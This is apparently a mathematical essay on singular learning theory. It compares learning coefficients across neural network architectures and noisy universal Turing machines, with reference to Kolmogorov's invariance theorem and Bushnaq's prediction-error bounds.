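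The same ambiguity affects architectures. Swapping the two outputs turns $(a^3,b)$ into $(a,b^3)$, up to the names of the parameters, so any criterion that doesn't depend on how we label outputs must admit both or reject both. Swapping the two members of each pair in a list changes the list's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can do the swap. But for $D$ copies of the network, swapping the outputs changes the learning coefficient by as much as $D/3$.

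## What if the emulation is built neuron by neuron, or is only approximate?

The network designs that people use rarely contain one another. For example, fixing some weights of a ReLU network does not turn it into a tanh network, so the inequality for contained families doesn't apply directly. But we can usually replace each unit of one network with a gadget, a small group of the other network's units that computes the same function exactly or approximately. Each exact gadget may add to the learning coefficient. Approximate gadgets leave an error that matters more as the data accumulate.

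### Exact gadgets

A unit that outputs the absolute value of its input is the sum of two ReLU units, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, extends this to every continuous activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. If the function has $M$ breakpoints, $M+1$ ReLU units can replace each unit that uses it. One sets the slope to the left of the first breakpoint, and each of the others changes the slope at one breakpoint. A network with $U$ units and $W$ weights, counting biases, then becomes a ReLU network of the same depth with at most $(M+1)U$ units and $(M+1)^2W$ weights. The factor is squared for weights because each connection between two hidden units becomes $(M+1)^2$ connections between two groups of $M+1$ units.

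In the other direction, two units of the given type replace each ReLU unit and the number of weights grows at most fourfold, but only on bounded inputs. With absolute values, for example, we can use

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12\left(|x| - |x-r| + r\right),$$

which is correct up to $x = r$ and wrong beyond it.

If each gadget has $g$ extra weights that must take particular values, then $N$ gadgets raise the upper bound on $\lambda$ from the inequality for contained families by $gN/2$. The value of $\lambda$ itself can also rise in proportion to $N$. A hard tanh unit passes its input through unchanged between $-1$ and $1$ and outputs the nearer of these two values otherwise. Suppose a hard tanh network with $N$ hidden units and no output bias computes a function of one input, and its $2N$ breakpoints all lie at different places inside the input range. The data then determine all $3N$ of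 the network's weights, so $\lambda = 3N/2$. A ReLU network of any size must have $2N$ breakpoints in the right places and the right change of slope at each. These are $4N$ conditions, so its $\lambda$ is at least $2N$. (With $2N+2$ units or more, it is at most $2N+1$.) The gap is therefore at least $N/2$, so no uniform additive bound holds between these two families, even if each may use whatever size suits the function best.

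The results are much better for activations with a single breakpoint. We can write $|z|$ as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$. If we do this for all $N$ units in a layer of absolute values, the $-z$ terms add up to one straight line. On bounded inputs, a ReLU unit with a large enough bias is always on, so two such units can supply the line. Any other spare units can be off, or always on as long as the total is still correct. A function of one input with $N$ breakpoints has $\lambda = N$ in the absolute-value network of width $N$. The two-unit gadget has $g = 2$ here, because one of the second unit's three weights can vary if the others compensate. The gadget therefore allows a coefficient as high as $2N$ in a ReLU network, while combining the linear terms gives $N+1$, which for $N = 100$ is 101 instead of 200.

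With $D$ inputs, the straight line has $D+1$ coefficients, so the shortcut adds at most $(D+1)/2$ to $\lambda$, whatever the width. It also works in reverse, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \frac12|z| + \frac12 z$. Suppose that both families have one hidden layer and one output, and that the range allowed for the weights grows without limit as the networks get wider. Each absolute-value network then sits inside some ReLU network, and vice versa, with only $D+1$ constrained parameters. The theorem for containment in both directions gives

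$$|\lambda^*_{\mathrm{abs}}(f) - \lambda^*_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(f)| \le \frac{D+1}2$$

for every function $f$ that these networks compute, where $\lambda^*$ is the greatest lower bound over all sizes. This is a genuine invariance theorem, if only for a small class of networks. It isn't vacuous, since a function of one input with $k$ breakpoints has a coefficient of at least $k$ in both families. But with more hidden layers, each unit in the next layer needs a straight-line correction of its own, and the cost of this construction grows with the width again.

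The overhead need not grow with the size of the learner, however. Suppose the smallest network of some piecewise-linear type that computes $f$ has $W$ weights. Yarotsky's translation gives a ReLU network for $f$ with at most $(M+1)^2W$ weights. Any sufficiently wide and deep ReLU network then has $\lambda(f) \le (M+1)^2W/2$ on bounded inputs, however many spare units it has, by the argument with switched-off units.

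### Storing a gadget once

A recurrent or looped network applies the same weights at every step. When we translate its units into another type, the gadgets also share their weights across steps. A unit that runs for a thousand steps therefore adds at most $g/2$ to the bound on $\lambda$, whereas a thousand separate units would add at most $500g$.

We can see the effect of sharing exactly in a network that computes parity, which is 1 if a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The network starts with $h_0 = 0$ and reads one bit at a time:

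$$h_t = |a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t| .$$

With $a_t = 1$ and $b_t = -1$ for all $t$, $h_t$ flips between 0 and 1 whenever $x_t$ is 1, and $h_n$ is the parity. Let the inputs be random bits, and give each weight a uniform prior on $[-2,2]$.

Suppose every step has its own weights. If the only 1 in the string is at position $t$, the output is $|b_t a_{t+1}\cdots a_n|$, which must equal 1. This gives $n$ independent conditions, one for each $t$. Apart from the signs, they are sufficient, so $\lambda = n/2$. If all steps instead share one $a$ and one $b$, the output for the same string is $|b|\,|a|^{n-t}$. The conditions then constrain only two quantities, $|a|$ and $|b|$, so $\lambda = 1$ for every $n \ge 2$. For strings of a thousand bits, the coefficients are 500 and 1, although the two networks carry out the same computation.

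Switching to ReLU units does not raise $\lambda$ here, with or without sharing. When $h$ and $x$ are bits, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2h)$ equals $|h-x|$, and both 2s can vary over a range without changing any output.

A loop can still require many bits. If each pass doubles the effect of an error in a weight, $T$ passes require $T$ more bits of precision in every constrained weight. For 20 constrained weights and 100 passes, this adds 2,000 bits at every tolerance but does not change $\lambda$.

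### Circuits and programs

The same contrast exists between two older measures of complexity, circuit size and program length. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. If we change the set of gates, we must replace every gate with a small circuit of new gates, so the circuit's size changes by a constant factor. A program written for another machine needs only one interpreter, however long the program is, so its length changes by an added constant.

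Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks*, prove both kinds of statement for descriptions measured in bits. Their neural networks use numbers of fixed finite precision and never reuse a weight. For any Boolean function, the shortest descriptions as such a network and as a circuit differ in length by at most a constant factor. The shortest program on a universal machine is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest circuit description, because the machine can store one interpreter for circuits.

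There is no such constant in the other direction. Pinon and colleagues describe a program that lists the Boolean functions of $n$ bits until it finds one whose shortest circuit description has at least $2^n$ bits, and then computes that function. The program has the same length for every $n$, so the gap between the two description lengths grows exponentially with $n$. But the program is extremely slow. If programs may run for only about $n^c$ steps, the ratio between the description lengths grows at most like $n^c\log^2 n$. For $c \ge 2$, it grows at least like $n\log n$ for some functions, such as parity. A program of fixed length computes the parity of any string, but a circuit needs at least $n$ nodes to depend on all $n$ bits, and describing each node's connections takes about $\log n$ bits.

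Longer descriptions also require more training data. Pinon and colleagues consider a learner that picks the shortest description consistent with its examples. To learn parity to a given accuracy from random strings, this learner needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on $n$ if it uses time-limited programs, but that must grow almost in proportion to $n$ if it uses circuits. The coefficients $1$ and $n/2$ in the parity networks suggest a similar gap, since the error of Bayesian prediction is about $\lambda$ divided by the number of examples. Pinon and colleagues leave open whether the gap can grow faster than linearly for other functions, and show that if it never does, then P ≠ NP.

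Lucius Bushnaq, who later wrote *From SLT to AIT*, suggested in an early proof sketch that $\lambda$ is related to circuit complexity in feedforward networks and, "sort of", to program length in recurrent ones. This is best read as a conjecture, since Bushnaq has said that the sketch contains many mistakes. When a commenter objected that the argument would only bound $\lambda$ from above, he agreed that the wording was misleading. Counting constrained weights supports the upper bound, and parity is consistent with the conjecture. But $\lambda$ can be far smaller than any count of gates or weights, as it is for the zero function in the networks of repeated squaring layers.

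### Gadgets that are only close

A tanh network can equal a ReLU network only if the function the ReLU network computes has no kinks, because sums and compositions of smooth functions are smooth. But it can approximate any ReLU network as closely as we like on any bounded set of inputs. Zhang, Lu and Zhao (2023), in *Deep Network Approximation*, prove that networks with most commonly used activation functions can do this. The approximating networks have the following sizes relative to the ReLU network.

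| Replacement for ReLU | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, SiLU, Softplus, ELU, Mish | ×1 | ×1 |
| $x\arctan x$ | ×2 | ×1 |
| ReLU² (the square of ReLU) | ×3 | ×1 |
| tanh, sigmoid | ×3 | ×2 |

These are the best factors Zhang and colleagues found, and they have no matching lower bounds. Polynomials and ratios of polynomials are not on the list, because a fixed-size network with such an activation can't get arbitrarily close to ReLU.

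The factors don't depend on how accurate the emulation is, because the accuracy comes from large weights. Let $\rho$ be the GELU function, a smooth curve that looks like ReLU from a distance. The function $\rho(Kx)/K$ is the same curve shrunk by a factor of $K$, and it differs from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ by at most $0.17/K$. The region where the two curves differ noticeably also narrows in proportion to $1/K$, so the mean squared difference falls as $1/K^3$. For inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$ and noise of variance 1, an inner weight of $K = 25$ gives a KL error of about $10^{-6}$.

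If we limit the size of the weights, some error always remains. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that the functions a fixed architecture computes with bounded weights form a closed set. So if such networks could get arbitrarily close to a function, one of them would compute it exactly, but no GELU network can exactly compute a function with a kink. If we remove the limit, the weights must grow without bound as the error approaches zero. Watanabe's free energy theorem assumes a compact parameter set, so it doesn't cover that case.

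It is harder to copy a smooth unit with ReLU units. A ReLU network of fixed size computes a function with a limited number of straight pieces, and with $P$ pieces on $[0,1]$ it must miss $x^2$ somewhere by at least $1/(8P^2)$, however large its weights are. Greater accuracy therefore requires a larger network. Yarotsky shows that depth helps a great deal. Let $g$ be the hat function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying $g$ to its own output $s$ times gives a sawtooth $g_s$ with $2^{s-1}$ teeth, and

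$$x - \sum_{s=1}^{J}\frac{g_s(x)}{4^s}$$

joins the points of the parabola at $2^J+1$ evenly spaced inputs. Its largest error is $4^{-(J+1)}$. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) builds this with at most five units per layer and a depth of about $\frac12\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ for an error of $\epsilon$. At any fixed depth, Yarotsky proves that the number of units must grow at least like a power of $1/\epsilon$.

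A feedforward network has to store a new copy of the hat function at every level, but a loop can store it once. The loop keeps three numbers, which start at $y = x$, $s = 1$ and $z = x$. Each pass replaces $y$ by $\frac12\mathrm{ReLU}(y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - \frac s2)$, subtracts the new $y$ from $z$, and divides $s$ by 4. After $J$ passes, $z$ is the sum above. Greater accuracy takes more passes but no more weights.

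### The price of a leftover error

When architecture $B$ can't realise the true function, we write $\delta$ for the smallest KL error it can reach. We can still define a finite $\lambda_B$ by measuring error relative to the best setting, and the free energy formula keeps its form. In the averaged version that *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives, the first term is $n$ times the expected loss per example at a best setting. That loss is $\delta$ higher than in an architecture $A$ that realises the function, so

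$$F_B - F_A \approx n\delta + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n .$$

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) points out that the formula's variance condition requires all the best settings in $B$ to give the same predictions. The condition fails if several approximations are equally good but give different predictions.

The term $n\delta$ grows faster than any multiple of $\log n$, so it eventually outweighs any reduction in $\lambda$. Suppose that $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda_B$ is 5 lower than $\lambda_A$. At first $B$ has the lower free energy, and the difference is largest, about 72 nats, when $n$ is 5 million. The two free energies are equal near $n = 9\times10^7$. At a billion examples, $B$'s is higher by almost 900 nats.

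*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the same equation, with an added constant, to predict when the posterior moves from one region of a single network's parameter space to another. If that constant favoured $B$ by 50 nats, the crossover would move to about $1.4\times10^8$. According to the paper, the formula describes the posterior well only for large enough $n$, and how large can be determined only by experiment.

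Watanabe describes such jumps as a phase transition in the sample size. A network may therefore start with a rough copy of a function and move to a finer one as the data accumulate. With $J$ sawtooth levels and inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the copy of $x^2$ has $\delta = 16^{-J}/60$. If each level in a feedforward network adds ten constrained weights, and we ignore constants, the fourth level's gain in accuracy starts to outweigh its complexity penalty at about 22 million examples, and the fifth level's at about 420 million. The number of levels grows like $\log n$ and each adds a penalty of about $5\log n$, so the total penalty for copying one squaring unit grows like $(\log n)^2$, which no fixed difference in $\lambda$ can describe. In the looped version, the number of constrained weights stays the same as levels are added.

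Limits on the weights can also distort $\lambda_B$. The best GELU copy of a ReLU unit uses the largest inner weight allowed, so it lies on the edge of the parameter region. The error still has a nonzero slope there in the direction of that weight, so that direction contributes 1 to the coefficient instead of $1/2$, and the upper bound of $d/2$ no longer applies. With a limit of 25, the slope is so small that the effect would be barely noticeable with fewer than tens of millions of examples.

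For these reasons, a finite-sample theorem should compare volumes at a given tolerance, not their exponents in the limit. The proof for exact containment adapts easily. Suppose that for every setting of $A$, the corresponding settings of $B$ have $r$ constrained parameters and leave a KL error of at most $\delta$ between the two networks' outputs. Splitting the total error into three parts instead of two gives

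$$V_B(\varepsilon) \ge C\,\varepsilon^{r/2}\,V_A(\varepsilon/9) \quad\text{for small } \varepsilon \ge 9\delta .$$

Since $n$ examples correspond to a tolerance of about $1/n$, the bound is useful up to roughly $n = 1/(9\delta)$, or about 110,000 examples for $\delta = 10^{-6}$. For larger $n$ we need a more accurate emulation, which may have a larger $r$ or a smaller $C$. A complete theorem would use the emulation that gives the tightest bound at each $n$.

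The GELU copy of a ReLU network shows why $C$ has to be part of the comparison. Take networks with one hidden layer and one output, with uniform priors on $[-1,1]$ for the ReLU weights and $[-25,25]$ for the GELU weights. The copy multiplies each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 25 and divides its outgoing weight by 25. No extra weight has to take a particular value, so $r = 0$. Comparing the volumes shows that each hidden unit contributes a factor of $25^{-2}$ to $C$, or about 9 bits. Within its range of tolerances, the GELU network therefore needs at most a fixed number of extra bits, the same for every function, as in Kolmogorov's theorem, but that number is proportional to the network's width.

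## Do universal Turing machines supply the missing theorem?

Kolmogorov's proof needs only one fixed prefix to make a universal machine run all of another machine's programs. Neural networks can rarely emulate each other with so small an addition, which is a reason to consider the learning coefficients of programs themselves. Programs are discrete, but a learning coefficient requires parameters that vary continuously. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) obtains such parameters from the probabilities that the universal machine misreads symbols of its program.

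### Programs with reading errors

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite set of states. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state, so a machine with $N$ symbols and $M$ states has $MN$ rows. Each row specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. A universal machine keeps this table on a tape of its own and looks up the relevant row at every step.

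A noisy code replaces each entry of the table with a probability distribution over the possible entries. Every time the universal machine reads an entry, it draws a fresh sample from its distribution. If an entry is "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01, about one read in a hundred gives "reject". The machine simulates $t$ steps on an input $x$, and $p(y|x,w)$ is the probability that it ends in state $y$. Ordinary programs are the noisy codes whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

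This is an architecture like any other. A distribution over $N$ symbols has $N-1$ free parameters, one over $M$ states has $M-1$, and one over three directions has 2. Each row therefore has $M+N$ parameters, and the table's $MN$ rows have $d = MN(M+N)$ in total. The prior is uniform.

The model needs one repair before the usual rules apply. Let $e(x,w)$ be the probability that the noisy code $w$ ends in the wrong state on input $x$. If the true function is deterministic, the KL error near a correct program is proportional to the average of $e$, not of $e^2$. Clift and colleagues prove that when the inputs are spread evenly over a finite set, every solution lies on the boundary of the parameter region, because some probability has to be exactly zero. A constrained parameter there contributes 1 to $\lambda$ instead of $1/2$, as happened at the edge of the GELU network's parameter region. Murfet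 and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, deal with this by replacing a small fraction of the outputs with coin tosses, in both the truth and the model. The KL error then stays between two constant multiples of

$$H(w) = \sum_x q(x)\,e(x,w)^2 ,$$

and the usual $1/2$ per constrained parameter is correct again. We use this smoothed model except where stated otherwise.

### A bound from program length

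Let $\mathfrak c(q)$ be the smallest value of $M'N'$ among Turing machines that give the right final state on every possible input, where $M'$ and $N'$ are the numbers of states and symbols that the machine uses. Clift and colleagues call this the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem, although it counts rows of a table and not bits. Their Theorem 4.1 is

$$\lambda \le \tfrac12 (M+N)\,\mathfrak c(q) .$$

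To prove it, take a correct program with the fewest rows. It never reads the rows for symbols and states it doesn't use, so any code that agrees with it on its $M'N'$ rows also computes the right function. Agreeing on those rows fixes $M'N'(M+N)$ parameters, and each of them adds at most $1/2$ to $\lambda$, by the same volume argument as for the upper bound of $d/2$.

Clift and colleagues state the theorem for the unsmoothed model, where it can fail. Suppose a machine with three symbols (blank, A and B) and 20 states runs for one step and must remain in its initial state on the inputs A and B. One state and at most three symbols are enough for this task, so the theorem gives $\lambda \le \frac12\cdot23\cdot3 = 34.5$. Only two entries affect the output, the next state after A and the next state after B, and each can go wrong in 19 ways. Under a uniform prior, the probability that an entry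 is wrong at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time is $\varepsilon^{19}$, so the two entries together give $\lambda = 38$, which exceeds the bound. Smoothing halves $\lambda$ to 19, and the theorem holds.

### Looking for an A

Clift and colleagues' main example is a problem called detectA. The input is a string of As and Bs, and the machine should end in the state "accept" if the string contains an A and in "reject" otherwise. With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows and 30 parameters. A simple program starts in "reject", moves right over the Bs, switches to "accept" at the first A and remains there.

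Theorem 4.1 does not improve on the upper bound of $d/2$ here. A solution needs both states and all three symbols, since the head reads a blank after passing a string of Bs. So $\mathfrak c(q) = 6$, and the theorem's bound is $\frac12\cdot5\cdot6 = 15 = d/2$.

Looking directly at the solutions gives a better bound. Clift and colleagues describe a solution near which 14 parameters can vary freely without changing the output, so $\lambda \le (30-14)/2 = 8$. We can lower this to 5 by counting only the parameters that must be fixed for the simple program to work. In the three rows for state "accept", the next state must be "accept", which fixes one parameter per row. In the row for A in state "reject", only the next state is fixed, which adds one more parameter. In the rows for B and for a blank in state "reject", the next state must be "reject" and the head must move right, which fixes three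 parameters per row. Before it finds an A, the head then never returns to a square it has written on, so it can write anything. In total, ten parameters are fixed.

Clift and colleagues also estimated $\lambda$ by sampling from the posterior, using 200 strings at a time, each with at least 4 letters and at most a chosen maximum. The estimates ranged from 8.1 for a maximum of 7 letters to 3.2 for a maximum of 10. All are far below 15, but the downward trend can't be real. Raising the maximum from 7 to 10 leaves every string of up to 7 letters with $4/7$ of its earlier probability, so the error of any code is at least $4/7$ of what it was, and $\lambda$ cannot fall. The standard deviations across data sets were between 1.0 and 3.5, and Clift and colleagues say that accurate estimates would need much longer runs. Their experiments also used the unsmoothed model, for which the two bounds of 8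 and 5 become 16 and 10.

In a second problem, the machine must accept strings with equally many As and Bs. The table has four symbols, six states and 240 parameters, so half the parameter count is 120. The estimates, from 100 strings, were about 4. However, the sampler used a flattened posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power $1/T$, where $T = \log 300 \approx 5.7$. According to the formula behind the estimates, a typical sampled code has an error of about $\lambda T/n$, or 0.22 nats per string. For strings of up to 7 letters, a code that ignores its input and accepts 17% of the time has an error of 0.46 nats. The sampled codes were therefore only about halfway from guessing to a solution, so the estimates give little information about very small tolerances.

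### Small programs in large code spaces

Theorem 4.1 is more useful when a small program sits in a large code space. With 10 symbols and 10 states, there are 2,000 parameters and the ceiling on $\lambda$ is 1,000, but a program with six rows has $\lambda \le 60$. With 100 symbols and 100 states, the ceiling is a million and the bound for a six-row program is 600.

The program is the same in both spaces, but the bound is ten times larger in the second. Some of this growth is in $\lambda$ itself. In the one-step problem, the smoothed model has $\lambda = M-1$ exactly, because each extra state adds another way to misread the two entries that matter. The coefficient is 19 with 20 states and 99 with 100 states, even though the machine can compute the function by doing nothing. So no constant independent of the code space can bound $\lambda$ in terms of the number of rows.

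Writing the table in binary removes this effect. Each square of the program then holds one bit and has one parameter, the probability of reading a 1. The machine that Clift and colleagues use stores each symbol or state in a single square, so it can run only tables with a given set of symbols and states. Murfet and Troiani see no theoretical obstacle to encoded alphabets or to a fully universal machine, and use the simpler design to keep hand calculation possible. For a universal machine $U$ with a binary program tape, every bit that a program uses adds at most $1/2$ and the unread bits are inert. Hence

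$$\lambda_U(f) \le \tfrac12\, C_U(f),$$

where $C_U(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ within the time limit.

### From one universal machine to another

If $V$ is another universal machine, then by Kolmogorov's theorem $C_U(f)$ and $C_V(f)$ differ by at most a constant, as long as the time limits allow for the interpreter's extra running time. The upper bounds on $\lambda_U(f)$ and $\lambda_V(f)$ then differ by at most half that constant. But this doesn't limit the difference between the coefficients themselves. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits on both machines, both coefficients are at most 500, but these bounds alone would allow one to be 500 and the other 5.

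To compare the coefficients directly, we need an interpreter that also reproduces the effects of misreading. For simplicity, suppose that a machine can misread only its program and remembers correctly whatever it has read. Suppose also that a fixed prefix of $r$ bits makes $U$ read the rest of its program exactly when $V$ would, and use each bit as $V$ would. With the prefix in place, a noisy program has the same output probabilities on both machines. The containment argument then gives

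$$\lambda_U(f) \le \lambda_V(f) + \frac r2$$

for every function $f$, if $U$ has enough tape and time. If $V$ can emulate $U$ in the same way with a prefix of $r'$ bits, the theorem for containment in both directions applies. It says that $\lambda_U^*(f)$ and $\lambda_V^*(f)$ differ by at most half the longer prefix, where $\lambda^*$ is the greatest lower bound over all tape lengths and time limits.

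This has the same form as Kolmogorov's theorem, but the condition on the interpreter is hard to meet. Many interpreters first translate a program into another format and then run the translation. Such an interpreter may read each bit once, where $V$ would read it a thousand times. A single misreading then affects the whole run instead of one step, so the two machines have different output probabilities. A more basic problem is that $\lambda^*$ is bounded.

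### Misreadings that do no harm

Suppose a program still gives the right output when the machine misreads one particular bit up to $s$ times during a run. Let $w$ be the probability of misreading that bit, and let the machine read all other bits correctly. A wrong output now requires at least $s+1$ misreadings, so its probability is at most proportional to $w^{s+1}$. An early lemma of Murfet's concludes that the expansion of the KL error in powers of $w$ starts at $w^{s+2}$ or later. The bit therefore adds at most $1/(s+2)$ to $\lambda$, and not the usual $1/2$. Since $H$ contains the square of the probability of a wrong output, we can sharpen this to

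$$\frac1{2(s+1)} .$$

For example, a program might read the bit three times and take the majority value. The majority is wrong with probability $3w^2 - 2w^3$, so $H$ behaves like $9w^4$ and the bit adds $1/4$ to the learning coefficient. If the program reads the bit only once, keeping the probability of a wrong output to at most one in a million requires $w \le 10^{-6}$, which takes about 20 bits of precision. With the majority vote, $w$ can be as large as about $0.0006$, which takes about 11 bits.

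The local coefficient $\lambda$ therefore reflects a program's robustness to errors as well as its length. Two programs of the same length that compute the same function can have different coefficients, and with enough data the posterior favours the one that tolerates more errors. A longer program can also have a lower coefficient than a shorter one.

The effect has no limit if the machine has enough time. Take any program of $m$ bits and put a fixed wrapper of $o$ bits in front of it. The wrapper counts the bits of the program, runs $2m+1$ copies of it side by side, and outputs the first answer on which $m+1$ copies agree. If the machine misreads the program at most $m$ times in total, at least $m+1$ copies are correct and the wrong ones can't outvote them. A wrong output therefore requires at least $m+1$ misreadings of the program, or a misreading of the wrapper. If we give all $m$ bits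 the same small probability of misreading, the calculation for one bit carries over, and together they add at most

$$\frac{m}{2(m+1)} < \frac12 .$$

The wrapper's bits add at most $o/2$, so $\lambda_U(f) \le (o+1)/2$ for every function that $U$ can compute, once the time limit is long enough. As the number of copies grows, the program's share tends to zero, and $\lambda_U^*(f) \le o/2$.

If the wrapper has 1,000 bits, no function has $\lambda_U^*$ above 500, even one whose shortest program has a billion bits. The two-sided bound between universal machines then holds for the same trivial reason as the bound between two fixed architectures.

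Program length still matters, but it affects the constant rather than the exponent. Voting helps only if a single run usually succeeds. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits, each read 100 times per run. If each read has a one-in-a-million chance of error, about one run in ten goes wrong, and a vote among 2,001 copies is almost certain to be right. Making errors that rare takes about 20 bits of precision for each program bit, or 20,000 in total. That total hardly changes as the tolerance shrinks, so it doesn't affect $\lambda$.

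The voting argument doesn't carry over directly to the published model, where the contents of the other tapes also become uncertain and the machine draws a new sample each time it reads an uncertain square. A tally of votes could then appear to change from one read to the next, so the vote would need a more careful design.

There is a further obstacle in that model. The final state comes directly from the row that the machine uses in the last step, so one misreading there is enough to spoil the output, and no program can tolerate misreadings everywhere. Murfet and Troiani therefore state their result for a chosen set $J$ of $d_J$ parameters, with no noise in the others. If the program tolerates any $C$ misreadings within the set, then

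$$\lambda_J \le \frac{d_J}{2(C+1)} .$$

They also work through the simple detectA program by hand, run for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Each of the 30 parameters corresponds to one possible misreading. For 24 of them, a single misreading never changes the output. The formula with $C=1$ bounds their total contribution by 6, half of what a parameter count would give. For each of the other six, a single misreading can change the output, and each adds $1/2$. The local coefficient at this program is therefore between 3 and 9, well below the 15 that a count of all 30 parameters would give.

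The two extra flat directions of $H$ don't reduce the contribution of the six parameters for harmful misreadings, although the second derivatives of $H$ would suggest a slightly different count. Murfet and Troiani find that $H$ curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions, because certain combinations of the six misreadings cancel to second order. Near the program, this cancellation would require a negative probability for one of the misreadings, so the two extra flat directions point out of the parameter region.

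### The choice of machine

In an appendix to the September 2026 version of *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani consider how much of this depends on the universal machine. They say that the geometry around a program's code does not belong to the program alone, and that it is probably unreasonable to expect a canonical geometry. Their main reason is that the geometry records how errors in the code change the output, and both the possible errors and their effects depend on how the machine executes the code. They also think that a program's internal structure is a property of its execution and that the table of rows does not determine it.

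They illustrate this with a universal machine that simulates programs step by step, except that when it recognises a certain part of a particular program, it looks up the result in a built-in table instead of computing it. This machine gives the same answers as one without the table, but the geometry no longer reflects any structure inside the skipped part.

This is close to the rigged machine $U_s$, whose built-in string only adds to the constant in Kolmogorov's theorem. The same argument works for the coefficient of a function if the interpreter also reproduces the effects of misreading. An ordinary machine can emulate the machine with shortcuts by storing the look-up table in its prefix, which makes $r$ large but keeps it fixed. The argument fails for the geometry around a single code, because adding a constant can't restore the pattern of errors that the shortcut removed.

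Clift and colleagues had already proposed exploiting this dependence by giving the universal machine special states that trigger whole subroutines, which amounts to writing programs in a higher-level language. This changes $\lambda$ for the functions that the subroutines help to compute. A search for programs can get stuck near codes that fit the data imperfectly but have a low learning coefficient, and they aimed to make this less likely by lowering the coefficient of the correct solutions.

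Even among machines that simulate every step, there are many choices. Murfet and Troiani derive the behaviour of their noisy machine by translating its steps into linear logic, a formal system that tracks how often a computation uses each of its inputs. The translation determines which samples the machine draws and where it uses them. Other translations could give a different geometry, and Murfet and Troiani don't claim that theirs is the only natural one. There are also many ways to turn programs into a continuous space without linear logic. In many of these, $\lambda$ would still be related to program length, because unused bits produce flat directions, but Murfet and Troiani expect no deeper connection between geometry and computation in a typical one.

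The time limit $t$ is another choice. A correct program may always halt within a hundred steps, but run much longer or never halt after a misreading. The geometry can therefore keep changing as $t$ increases, even after the correct runs have finished. Murfet and Troiani fix $t$ for convenience and describe this as a limitation.

Their doubts concern the geometry around individual codes, which contains much more information than the coefficient of a function. That coefficient is a minimum over all the codes that compute the function, so it could be stable even if the geometry around each code were not. Murfet and Troiani also consider whether some aspects of the geometry are independent of the machine to some degree, as Kolmogorov complexity is. But they write that "there is no present theory which makes such claims", and that it is unclear what statement to hope for.

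## Can the theorem be recovered for prediction error?

Programs and networks can both make predictions, so we can compare them by how well they predict, though we measure a program's complexity by its length and a network's by its learning coefficient. In *From SLT to AIT*, a September 2025 post, Lucius Bushnaq bounds the total prediction error of Bayesian learning, first over programs and then over networks. SLT is singular learning theory, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field built around Kolmogorov complexity. For two universal machines, the result is close to Kolmogorov's theorem. For a machine and a network, he offers two conjectures, one for each direction of the comparison.

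### Learning with every program at once

The learner receives inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ one at a time. Before seeing each label $y_i$, which is 0 or 1, it predicts the probability that the label is 1. Its error is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual label, so predicting $\frac12$ every time gives an error of one bit per label. A program $\mu$ generates the labels and may use randomness. The inputs can come from any source, whereas Watanabe's theorems assume independent draws from one distribution. The bounds therefore still hold if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs is later given indoor ones.

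Bushnaq's first learner treats every string of $T$ bits as a program that reads an input and prints a probability. It gives all $2^T$ strings the same prior weight and updates by Bayes' rule. Write $E_U$ for its expected total error over $n$ labels on the universal machine $U$, and $E_\mu$ for the expected total error of someone who knows $\mu$, which is zero if $\mu$ is deterministic. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has $C_U(\mu) \le T$ bits, then

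$$E_U \le E_\mu + C_U(\mu)$$

for every $n$. Not knowing a 1,000-bit program therefore costs at most 1,000 bits in total, even over a billion labels.

The proof starts with the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the successive labels. By Bayes' rule, this product equals the average, over all programs, of the probability that each gives to the whole list of labels. The total error is $-\log_2$ of this average. If the machine never reads past the end of the shortest program for $\mu$, the remaining $T - C_U(\mu)$ bits can take any values, so at least a fraction $2^{-C_U(\mu)}$ of all strings predict exactly as $\mu$ does. The average is then at least this fraction times the probability that $\mu$ gives to the labels, and taking $-\log_2$ gives the bound.

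The prior is uniform over strings of fixed length, but it still favours short programs, because a short program leaves more bits unread and so has more copies. Solomonoff's prior already gives a program $p$ a weight of $2^{-|p|}$, and *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, an online discussion, asks whether such copies make it reward shortness twice. They don't. A 1,000-bit program has nearly $2^{1000}$ versions of 2,000 bits, padded with code that never runs, but each has a weight of only $2^{-2000}$, so together they add less than the weight of the original, and any other program can be padded in the same way. Under the uniform prior, however, the padding alone produces the preference for short programs, much as inert parameters do in a network.

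### Limits on time and memory

No computer can run this learner, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish printing its answer. Bushnaq therefore stops the machine after $t$ steps, or as soon as it runs out of its $s$ cells of memory. The true program $\mu$ may not fit within these limits, but the proof works equally well for any program $\mu^*$ that does:

$$E_U \le E_{\mu^*} + C_U(\mu^*) .$$

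The bounded learner thus predicts nearly as well as the best short program that runs within the limits, but even that program may predict poorly. Bushnaq observes that many real problems do have efficient predictors, and says he doesn't know why.

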